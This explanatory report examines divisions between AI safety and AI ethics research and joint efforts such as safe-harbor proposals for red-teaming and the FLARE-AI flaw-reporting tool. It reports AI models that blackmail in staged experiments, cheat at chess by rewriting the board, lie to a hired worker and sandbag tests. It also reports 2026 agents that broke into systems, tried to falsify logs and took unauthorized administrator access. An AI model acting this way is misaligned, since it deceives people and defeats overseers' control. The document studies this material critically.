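One study found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field and called this evidence of a "schism". The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics scholars. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the fields lowers each field's own figure but counts only once in the overall figure.

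As an example, made-up totals that match the published percentages would be 735 links between two safety researchers, 568 between two ethics scholars and 265 across the fields. Safety researchers would then have 735 of their 1,000 links within their own field, or 73.5%, and ethics scholars would have 568 of 833, or 68.2%. Altogether, 1,303 of the 1,568 links, or 83.1%, would be within a field.

The sum works only if every link joins two people who each count as either safety or ethics. But 51% of the 4,564 authors were mixed, and the sum leaves them out. The same relation holds, within rounding, for all ten sets of percentages that Roytburg and Miller published, so it is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

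Perhaps the calculation assigned each mixed author to whichever field dominated that author's work. Leaving out links to mixed authors can't be the full explanation if the study followed its own definitions. Under those definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would be on both their records and its terms would make at least one of them mixed. Without mixed authors, there would be no links between the fields, yet about 17% of the counted links cross between them.

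Either way, Roytburg and Miller misdescribe the figure when they say that four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively in one field. Half of the repeat authors had used terms from both lists. If the calculation assigned those authors to a side, a paper by two people who write mostly about safety and sometimes about bias would count as evidence of separation.

People do still write mostly with others who lean the same way. With two groups of similar size, chance would put only about half of the links inside a field, and the actual share was well above what Roytburg and Miller got by shuffling the labels at random. The finding is solid, but the divide it shows is milder than a schism.

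The study's safety list also includes "jailbreaking", "prompt injection" and "guardrails", so the study counts an ethics scholar who writes about jailbreaks as at least partly a safety researcher. Its ethics list includes "misinformation" and "deepfakes", so a safety researcher who gets a model to produce misinformation counts as partly an ethics scholar. The study therefore can't show whether ethics scholars have taken up jailbreaks, and the 51% may exaggerate how many people work seriously in both fields.

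Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separate two authors. People who have written a paper together are one step apart, and people who haven't but share a co-author are two steps apart. Five steps or fewer separated 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics scholar, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random.

| Steps allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics scholars | One of each |
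|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics scholar was more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics scholar. Both rates were below the 21.5% expected by chance. Ethics scholars may be less connected to one another because they work in smaller or more scattered groups, not because they are estranged. By seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field was no longer statistically significant.

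Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, and they take this to mean that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore has nothing to do with safety and ethics, and would appear in any network where a few senior people put their names on a lot of papers.

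Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy measure of influence. They acknowledge that their results show "social and institutional separation" but not necessarily a lack of shared ideas. Most researchers cite many people they have never written with.

### How often the two fields mention each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to measuring citation. They collected 3,555 papers, 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety. The safety papers included many preprints, which are released before peer review. An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, read all but 19 of the papers in full. It scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly its authors engaged with the other field, and again on how far they combined the two fields' ideas. A paper that never mentioned the other field scored 1 for engagement, and one that cited it in passing scored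 2.

About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then used the scores to sort the papers into four modes of engagement.

| Mode | What the authors do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Ignore the other field or barely mention it | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Acknowledge the other field but keep to their own agenda | 72 |
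| Critical bridging | Set out the disagreements and look for problems to share | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | 32 |

Fewer than one paper in a hundred is openly hostile, so if distrust affects what researchers cite, it mostly goes unstated and is hard to detect. A researcher who despises the other field may write the same paper as one who has never heard of it. Many authors also have no reason to mention the other field. For example, a paper that introduces a new way to measure bias in lending decisions doesn't need to discuss whether AI will take over the world.

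Most of the confrontational papers come from the ethics side. Among papers that refer to the other field, 5.5% of the ethics papers (roughly two dozen) are confrontational, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers (about half a dozen). This fits Häggström's earlier conclusion, from his own reading, that the ethics side tells the safety side to be quiet.

The difference may partly come from where people argue. Safety researchers do much of their arguing on internet forums such as LessWrong, which the study doesn't cover, so the study may miss their rudest remarks. Even among the ethics papers that mention safety research, more than nine in ten don't try to discredit it.

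Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found signs that the fields are converging. They used software to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and compared the two fields' averages year by year. Safety papers have moved toward ethics papers more than the reverse. In about 2024, ethics papers also began to cover jailbreaks and cyberattacks. They warn that AI writing tools may have produced some of the recent similarity by making everyone's prose sound alike.

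None of the 91 papers classed as bridging or confrontation deals with making models robust against attack. Jailbreaks seem to have become a topic at ethics conferences without the two fields arguing about them or working on them together in their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think this kind of separation leads people to rediscover methods the other field already has.

The study has other limits. An AI model judged engagement, and "barely mentions" is an imprecise category. The researchers also left out work that calls itself sociotechnical AI safety, which combines safety research with social science and is where one would expect to find people who cite both sides. Most importantly, the scores show whether authors mentioned the other field, but not which findings they knew about and left out, and neither study examines motives. To show that distrust decided what someone cited, a study would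 need evidence that the person knew of a relevant finding and omitted it because of who had produced it.

### What researchers give as their reasons

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They asked why so few researchers in these fields run experiments, surveys, interviews or other studies with human subjects, not why they cite some findings over others. The two fields also differ in this choice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics scholars often involve the people whom a system affects, while safety researchers almost never do.

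The researchers rated practical obstacles highest. On a scale from 0 to 4, they gave lack of time 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, and doubts about whether such studies are useful or robust 1.2. One interviewee had lost a major grant and could not run a study that would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000.

In the interviews, one technical researcher thought there was "probably some prejudice" against academia among safety researchers, because much of the good safety research has come from outside it. The same researcher suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers. A policy manager thought that people trust AI companies' scientists too readily, since the companies want their models to look robust. Technical researchers valued human studies less than social researchers did and worked less often with people from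 other disciplines.

A technical interviewee complained that red-teaming reports often give too little detail about how an attack succeeded for anyone to reproduce it or draw general lessons. Companies' nondisclosure agreements make this problem worse for jailbreaks. A careful scholar might not cite such a result, regardless of who found it.

Bo and colleagues recruited participants mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together. The people most hostile to the other side probably didn't attend, and participants may not have recognized or admitted their own prejudices. Their answers make it plausible that ordinary obstacles explain much of the separation, but can't rule out that distrust matters more among people who stay away from such conferences.

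Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how the safety community produces and spreads its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, which they argue reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career based on what people say there, and then works on language models while reading safety papers in the evenings.

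Someone like this could become well read in AI safety without reading an ethics paper or feeling any hostility toward ethics scholars. But Ahmed and colleagues studied only the safety community in depth, so their work can't show whether ethics scholars are less insular. Roytburg and Miller's figures don't suggest a large difference.

Publishing outside academic channels can cause distrust. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers far too slow for work on the newest models. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write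 academic papers, and were too busy.

When safety research appears as a blog post, readers who rely on peer review may see only unfamiliar authors and donors they have been warned about. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compared academics' old suspicion of the safety community to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Natural language processing researchers also complained that newcomers from the safety field kept reinventing existing methods. This distrust gives each side fewer chances to discover the other's useful work.

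Transformer's article is unfavorable to the AI safety field, although the publication discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. A reader who judged articles by their funders would have expected a more favorable one.

### The blackmail experiments

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models played an assistant at a fictional company. Each model had a goal to pursue for the company and learned from an email that an employee who might interfere with that goal was having an affair. Models sometimes used the affair to blackmail the employee.

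People who fear losing control of AI could take the blackmail result as a warning, because nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone. The experimenters encouraged that reading by describing models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals". Others dismissed the result as staged because the researchers had invented the company, the affair and the email. The most thorough methodological criticism came from inside a safety organization, so distrust alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

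*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on "scheming", a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers don't want, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and was famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Earlier researchers had noted down their animals' most impressive moments without counting the rest.

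Summerfield and colleagues point out that the researchers who ran the blackmail experiment admitted, in supplementary material, that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They conclude that the experiment showed models can resort to blackmail, but gave little evidence of how often they would in ordinary use. They compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly but may be law-abiding offstage.

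They also wanted proper controls. In some experiments on scheming, researchers told a model to solve as many problems as possible and also to shut itself down, then reported its wavering as resistance to being switched off. Running the same conflict with a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then giving it information that another is better, would show how much of the behavior comes from contradictory instructions. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test, researchers had instructed or trained the models to do this, so they could just have been obeying.

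Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 model cheated at chess, because it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games. They also say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously. But they warn of groupthink, since most of the papers come from a small, tight-knit group of people who expect superhuman AI soon. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they discuss had been peer reviewed.

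An example from Summerfield and colleagues shows how a finding can lose its qualifications as people repeat it. In 2023, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 described how the model pretended to be blind to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. Summerfield and colleagues add that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. The prompts are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

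Häggström had cited the same incident in 2024 as a sign that GPT-4 could already manipulate people, along with an experiment in which a model lied about insider trading. He called both cases isolated and relatively harmless, but didn't mention the researcher's part in the first case. The insider-trading researchers had said that they had only a single example and could not conclude how likely such behavior was. His use of these cases suggests that people who already find a danger plausible are less likely to ask how a frightening example came about, a bias unrelated to distrust of the other camp.

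In the escapes of 2026, which nobody had scripted, agents broke into real systems and tried to falsify their logs. That makes "it was staged" a much weaker reply to the general worry that models will do harmful things to reach a goal. The escapes don't show that models will commit blackmail, and they don't fix the flaws in the earlier experiments' methods. But they led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise some of their views, so at least for them, better evidence mattered more than which camp it helped.

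### Why a jailbreak is easier to believe

The UK AI Security Institute also reported that its red team had jailbroken every model it tried, a finding that suits skeptics well. Safety researchers produced both this finding and the blackmail experiments, but the two claims need different evidence. A skeptic who accepts the first and rejects the second isn't necessarily biased, though they may look it.

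A single successful jailbreak proves that someone can get a model to give forbidden help. Testers' use of strange and artificial prompts doesn't weaken that proof, because criminals can use them too. The alarming claim about blackmail concerns what a model tends to do when nobody is steering it. An artificial setup is a serious objection to that claim, because the setup may have steered the model. Most of the objection disappears if people cite the experiments only to show that a model is capable of blackmail under pressure.

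A jailbreak is also easier to judge than scheming, because an expert can read the model's answer and decide whether it would help someone attack a computer network. To call an act scheming, researchers have to decide what the model was trying to do, and Summerfield and colleagues complain that they often made that decision by choosing words such as "pretending".

Distrust can still play a part here. A jailbreak embarrasses the company that sells the model, so nobody suspects the finder of advertising for it. A blackmail experiment could embarrass the company or advertise its model, since a model that can plot sounds impressive. Someone who already believes that Anthropic's warnings are marketing will discount its blackmail results more than a jailbreak of its models. This is sensible up to a point, as readers of medical research are also more careful with a trial funded by the drug's manufacturer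 but still read it.

Critics are sometimes less strict about results they like. Newport cited Aisle's test of small models as evidence against the alarm over Mythos, even though the test's preselected code and hints steered the models at least as much as the fictional emails did in the other experiment.

### How much is left for distrust to explain?

Most of the missing citations between the two fields probably have more ordinary causes than distrust. Ethics scholars and safety researchers often study different problems, publish in different places and learn of new work from different people. Some claims in both fields also rest on weak evidence, which is a good reason not to cite them. These causes explain better than hostility why thousands of papers never mention the other field, because hostile authors would at least sometimes say so.

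Distrust is easier to see when people do discuss the other side. Hanna was mistaken about where the lead author of *AI 2027* worked, and this mattered because her opinion of the forecast depended partly on where she thought it came from. Häggström infers from ethics scholars' weak replies that they have no good arguments against the danger of extinction, then looks for psychological explanations. People who are already explaining their opponents' errors have less reason to keep checking that those are errors.

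Separate venues and distrust also reinforce each other. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, argue that the picture of two opposed camps is partly false but still affects whom people trust. Researchers who privately agree with the other side may keep quiet because they think they are alone. Bristow and colleagues therefore ask people to become "surprising validators", who say publicly when the other side is right. Summerfield and colleagues, working inside a safety institute, did something close to this when they criticized the evidence for scheming. Transformer quoted their paper at length, so the criticism reached at least some readers in the safety community.

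Bristow and colleagues also recommend testing disputed claims where possible, and researchers could test this one. They could show ethics scholars and safety researchers the same summary of a jailbreak study, telling each participant that the study came from an AI company, a safety nonprofit or Gebru's institute. They would then ask participants how reliable they found the study and whether they would cite it. If the named source made little difference to the answers, distrust would be a poor explanation for why people leave out certain findings.

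A study of existing papers would be less controlled but closer to real behavior. Researchers could take papers on jailbreaks from a single conference, to hold venue and subject constant, and list the earlier findings that each author had good reason to mention. If ethics scholars still left out relevant work by safety researchers much more often than other authors did, or the reverse, differences in venue or subject could not explain it. The researchers would also have to grade the quality of the omitted work, ideally without knowing who wrote it.

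## What have the two sides written and built together?

After the attack on Hugging Face, skeptics and safety researchers asked for many of the same remedies, but mostly in separate essays and interviews. Some have also worked together. A joint effort counts as a coalition if people from both sides agree on one specific claim or demand and do something together beyond signing their names.

The demand has to be specific because everyone can agree that AI should be safe, including the companies that sell it. Signatures aren't enough because signing takes so little effort. The 2023 pause letter had a specific demand and signers from both sides, but signing it committed nobody to further work.

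How much the two sides have worked together also depends on whether Narayanan and Kapoor count as skeptics, a label they reject. They helped write both the joint essay with Kokotajlo's team and every paper in a long project on reporting flaws in AI, so there is much less cooperation if they are not counted.

### An essay by rival forecasters

In July 2025, Kapoor and Carlini attended a two-day workshop with Thomas Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted the workshop. They looked for a strong disagreement about the next few years of AI and were surprised when they couldn't find one.

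Carlini wrote a first draft of what they agreed on, using conversations he'd had there and elsewhere. Larsen, Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and another *AI 2027* forecaster, Eli Lifland, then reworked it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Many of its eleven points depend on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both teams think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that it would stop being normal if that happened within a decade. So they disagree mainly about whether strong AGI will arrive that soon.

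Three of the points concern security. The two teams agree that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. They conclude that alignment must not be the last or only defense, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and set up controls that work even if it is. For example, a company could let an agent draft payments but require an employee to release them, which protects the money even if the agent is misaligned.

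They also agree that today's AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centers, technology companies or government decisions. This rule is easy to accept for nuclear weapons but harder to follow at technology companies, which are trying to automate as much of their own research as they can. Eight months after the essay appeared, OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken administrator control of an internal server, though nobody had meant to give them that access.

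The third point is a list of demands. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they think their systems are safe. Independent auditors should test systems both during and at the end of training. Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and independent researchers need safe harbors, meaning promises that nobody will sue or ban them for good-faith testing. Testing during training turned out to matter, because an audit of finished products would have missed the prototype that did most of the hacking of Hugging Face.

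### What the essay omits, and what 2026 overtook

None of the eleven points deals with open-weight models. An auditor can inspect a developer, but not everyone who downloads a model and alters it. Agreement on open-weight models would have been harder, since Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can limit dangerous abilities to a small group. The two teams also left out jailbreaks, filters and companies' legal liability. No point concerns discrimination or surveillance, which ethics scholars study.

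Some of the shared forecasts soon looked outdated. The two teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The cryptographic discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make that look much too cautious. The teams also thought that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool that couldn't work by itself for long, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked for four days without anyone directing them.

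They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though Kokotajlo's team agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance it would arrive by 2030, Larsen by 2033 and Lifland by 2035. All three had given earlier dates that April. A year later the trend had reversed, and in its November 2026 timelines update, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

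The teams also thought AI might match or beat human experts by 2027 or 2028 on all the ability tests that the leading companies were citing when they made the forecast. That forecast has done better, since models had largely solved many of those tests by late 2026. The prediction that AI may still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably runs to the end of 2029, so it is too early to judge.

The security demands mostly still apply after these changes, because the two teams chose measures they thought sensible whatever happened. Their agreement about control is less likely to last. Kokotajlo's team accepts that controls can manage weaker systems but expects them to fail as AI becomes superhuman, when only alignment would help. If such systems arrive in a year or two, as his team thinks they may, it will soon stop agreeing with Narayanan and Kapoor about what to rely on.

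Six people from both sides wrote the essay, which makes several specific claims. This took more work than signing a statement, because they had to find wording they all believed. But they didn't go on to audit a company or protect a whistleblower together. They said they were still collaborating on ways to measure which team's forecast was coming true, which would be joint work on forecasting rather than security. The two sides have therefore made a joint statement but not yet formed a coalition. The essay is still useful, and one reader thanked them for taking away the argument that caution is pointless because experts disagree.

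### The safe harbor letter

The essay's call for safe harbors repeated a proposal that Narayanan and Kapoor had helped write the year before. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wanted to protect outsiders who look for faults in AI products. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which the terms of service usually forbid. The company can close the researcher's account or even sue.

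The proposal cites a report by Marcus and the concept artist Reid Southen that companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Southen is also one of the proposal's 23 authors. Even if nobody sues, a suspension can harm a researcher who needs the same account for other work.

Longpre and colleagues describe the effects on research, based on informal discussions with people who do this kind of testing. Some testers choose milder attacks than they think necessary, or test text when images would be more revealing. Others wait until someone else has tried something similar without being punished. People who find a serious flaw may tell only a few friends. Companies run access programs for researchers, but applicants without contacts at the company may never hear back. These accounts are impressions rather than survey results, so they don't show how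 much research companies have prevented.

Under the proposal, companies would make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company wouldn't sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it wouldn't suspend their accounts either. Researchers need both because, even with legal protection, they can't test a model if the company suspends their accounts.

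Studying a company's AI model can carry legal risk. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, OpenAI tried to get a *New York Times* copyright lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

A criminal could also claim to be a researcher. The proposal would protect only people who obey the law and the disclosure rules, which a court could check afterward. Checking afterward works for lawsuits but is less reassuring for account access, because someone who has obtained instructions for a weapon already has them by the time anyone checks. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that trusted universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could at least offer a proper appeal after a suspension. Advance approval would still exclude some good researchers,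 but a company could no longer choose only the ones it liked.

An open letter published with the proposal in March 2024 made the same request. It eventually had more than 350 signers, according to Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. They had examined seven leading developers and found that none offered researchers full protection. Most existing promises covered only ordinary security research, such as showing how to break into another customer's account. Meta also kept the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

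OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include research on flaws in its models and some academic work on safety. It did so after seeing an early draft of the proposal, before the letter was public. Klyman and colleagues mention that Anthropic started paying for universal jailbreaks after the proposal came out, but they don't claim that the proposal led to this. Anthropic's program gave some researchers a way to take part, but it came with a nondisclosure agreement that limited what they could say.

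The letter made a specific request, but it doesn't qualify as a coalition because the signers only had to sign. The test measures cooperation rather than success. A few researchers who sent OpenAI a draft got a company to change its rules, which many larger efforts have failed to do.

### Thirty-four authors and one definition

Later in 2024, the group behind the proposal had hundreds of volunteers at the DEF CON hacker convention try out a system for reporting flaws. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *FLARE-AI*, a paper on the reporting tool that grew out of this work. Each volunteer received a description of what a model was meant to do, then submitted evidence that it did something else. An independent panel settled disputes.

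In October, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton held an online workshop on outside testing with Chowdhury's organization, Humane Intelligence. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reports that many speakers wanted stronger legal and technical protection for testers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, followed in 2025, with 34 authors from 24 organizations. It sets out how developers should receive reports from outsiders and what they owe the people who send them.

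The unusually mixed list of authors includes Narayanan and Kapoor as well as the ethics scholars Nelson and Chowdhury. Those from the safety side include Markus Anderljung of GovAI, which studies how to govern advanced AI, and Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Carlini was also an author. Others worked for Google, Microsoft, companies that run reward programs for hackers, and Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse.

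The two sides could work together partly because they defined a flaw very broadly, as any condition or behavior that lets an AI system violate a policy, written or unwritten, on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This covers both a jailbreak that produces advice on biological weapons and a hiring tool's tendency to mark down women. An ethics scholar and a safety researcher can therefore support the same reporting system without agreeing on which flaw is worse.

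The two sides disagree again about what to fix first. A company with a hundred reports and ten engineers has to set priorities, and the definition doesn't provide them. Under the 2025 plan, reporters would add labels that help with this, but a person at the company will usually make the choice.

Longpre and Appel summarize the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would submit reports in a standard format, stating the system, the time, the policy violated and how to reproduce the problem. They would also say how often the problem occurs, because a screenshot looks the same whether a chatbot gives a forbidden answer once in 500 attempts or 400 times.

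Developers would run a proper reporting program, accept safety problems as well as security ones, and promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, including companies that build products on someone else's model. It would set a date for telling the public and handle requests for more time.

This effort passes the test because people from both sides agreed on a specific plan and some of them went on to build part of it. But few of the authors came from the safety side. Most came from universities, security companies and organizations concerned with present harms, and none came from Kokotajlo's team or FAR.AI.

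### Twelve ways to report a flaw

The two sides built FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a free website and open-source program released on July 1, 2026. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems from AI companies, security agencies and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The table shows the five problems they found and how they tried to solve them.

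| Problem | Example from the audit | FLARE-AI's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Systems are hard to find and understand | Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's; only 3 of the 12 accept anonymous reports | A list of 15 systems, with advice on when to use each |
| It is unclear what they accept | Google defines four kinds of attack through prompts but takes only three in its security program | Accepts every kind of flaw |
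| They collect inconsistent information | One has 7 fields to fill in, another 53; most don't ask separately how the user reached the model | 6 required fields, and up to 30 in all |
| They share too little | There is little sign that AI companies pass reports on to competitors | One report can go to many recipients |
| They give little guidance on illegal material | Only one of the 12 explains what to do about sexual images of children | Sends the user to the proper authorities |

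The last problem can get a well-meaning person into serious legal trouble, because possessing such images is a crime in many places, even as evidence that a model produced them. Someone who attaches one to a report may be breaking the law, and so may whoever receives it.

The audit's figures on sharing make companies look better than they should. It counts 8 of the 12 systems as coordinating with other organizations, including systems run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the count is based on whether an organization has a process for sharing, not how often it uses that process. The company systems also mainly handle security flaws. For instance, the Anthropic form in the audit is separate from the company's reward program for jailbreaks.

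Hackers who send reports told the FLARE-AI team that they would give up on a long form, while the companies that read the reports wanted every detail that might help them reproduce a problem. So FLARE-AI shows extra questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. Without FLARE-AI, someone reporting the same security flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the coordination center CERT/CC would have to complete at least 30 required fields on four separate forms.

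### One report, from a student to the developers

Suppose a graduate student, Ines, discovers a jailbreak that gets chatbots from three companies to help with hacking. She answers three yes-or-no questions on the FLARE-AI website, reporting that nobody has been harmed yet, that someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and that no sexual images of children are involved. The program classifies her report as a vulnerability. If she had reported such images, she would have been advised whom to contact and could not have continued.

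She then names the three models and their versions, and notes whether she used each company's app or connected to the model through other software. This matters to the companies because the same model may have different filters in different products. She explains how to reproduce the jailbreak and rates the harm it could do to one person and to society. Researchers had asked for separate ratings because a flaw such as flattery can look trivial in one conversation but do a lot of damage across millions. Ines adds that she hopes to publish her findings within a month.

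The program turns her answers into a file that other organizations' software can read. It suggests recipients based on the models she named, and she decides who gets the report. She can also download it and send it herself. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, so someone who hacked the website would not find a collection of unfixed flaws.

A report can go to CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University that since 1988 has brought together people who find software flaws and companies that can fix them. According to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the report enters VINCE, the online system the center uses for ordinary software flaws. The center's staff and a specialist AI security team review it and, if they think it justified, arrange for the affected companies to receive it.

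The center can also look for affected products that Ines didn't know about. If a school's homework helper uses one of the three models, its maker may need to act too. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the FLARE-AI team and leads the center's work on AI security, points out that someone who finds a flaw in one product usually doesn't check whether every other company's product has it. Her staff can give the flaw a number in CVE, the standard public catalog of security flaws, and publish a note about it. Ideally, the companies would have repaired their models by then, and Ines could publish her paper.

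Each company still decides whether to act. A jailbreak is harder to declare fixed than a programming error. A repair may reduce how often it works from 40 attempts in 100 to 1 in 100, so someone has to decide what counts as a successful repair. Companies often update their models without telling users, so Ines may later be unable to reproduce the jailbreak even if the company never fixed it properly. The center may also need to ask her for more information, since its form has 13 required fields and FLARE-AI's has 6.

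Ines can't yet count on all of this working. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), the tool's lead developers, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, call it a demo that delivers reports to only a few organizations. Carnegie Mellon says VINCE is connected to it. For many other recipients, Ines would still have to download her report and send it herself. The tool saves her from writing the report a dozen times, which Zhu and colleagues estimate could take a day or more, but she would still need an address for each of those recipients.

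No one has shown that FLARE-AI leads to more repairs. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to improvements in the form. Longpre and colleagues leave to later research whether the tool gets more people to report flaws or companies to respond faster. If two rival companies received a report of the same jailbreak through FLARE-AI and both fixed it, that would be better evidence than another round of interviews.

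Chowdhury told WIRED that the tool could be useful to many developers (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*). But she said that the people running such a system may have to deal with a flood of reports, many of them trivial, and that they need backing from organizations with authority. Making reports easier to send increases their number. CERT/CC can lend the project some authority, and so could the US government under a House bill that members of the group advised on.

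### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

A month after FLARE-AI appeared, the safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave made a stronger proposal. They wanted companies to make four changes immediately. First, secrecy agreements would let researchers warn governments and other affected developers about a jailbreak, and describe it in general terms once the company had fixed it. Second, companies would publish their criteria for grading jailbreaks and let an independent expert hear appeals. Third, they would accept reports all year, on more than one kind of harm. Fourth, they would routinely share what they learn with one another.

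The leading companies already have an agreement for sharing such information through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry group. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to use it heavily and publish how much they use it.

Their longer-term plan is an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them by one standard, and tell all affected companies and government bodies at the same time. The finder would have to keep the jailbreak private for a limited period and could then publish it and receive a reward. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were, and how long repairs took.

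This is close to the Disclosure Coordination Center that Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors proposed the year before. Both groups copied the idea from CERT/CC's work on ordinary software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call FLARE-AI "a concrete first step" toward their clearinghouse. FLARE-AI delivers a report, but it doesn't grade the flaw, pay the finder or set a deadline, so most of the clearinghouse doesn't exist yet.

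The two plans differ on whether people who report flaws must identify themselves. FLARE-AI accepts anonymous reports because some people fear retaliation. The clearinghouse would check the identity of everyone who submitted a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are thinking of flaws that could help someone build a weapon, and they cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has been training members to jailbreak models. Identity checks make sense for an organization that would discuss such flaws with the people who find them, but less sense for an employee who wants to report that her company's hiring software discriminates. A single institution could probably handle both kinds of report by checking identities only for the most dangerous material, but neither group has worked out which material that would include.

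Money could cause another dispute. The companies would pay for the rewards, so they may be tempted to press for lower grades. Karpf has the same worry about evaluators inside Anthropic. The temptation would be smaller if every company paid a fixed amount whatever the clearinghouse found, though a company could still threaten to leave.

### Who has joined, and who stayed away

Companies have been more willing to give advice than to change their rules. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Cohere and Hugging Face commented on FLARE-AI, and Avijit Ghosh, a researcher at Hugging Face, helped lead it. Longpre and colleagues worked with organizations including developers and public bodies, and report that several have committed to connecting their systems to it. But a month after FLARE-AI's release, Google's and Meta's own programs still excluded jailbreaks.

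By then, Anthropic had come closest to what both groups of researchers had asked for. Its program for finding jailbreaks in Fable 5 meets nearly all of their requests, and it explicitly lets people report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic started the program after the government's order against Fable 5, so the researchers deserve little of the credit, though they had worked out what a good program would look like before the company suddenly needed one.

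The FLARE-AI team did not consult SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they spoke mostly to North Americans and Europeans. A report about an open-weight model is also less useful, because it can improve only the next version.

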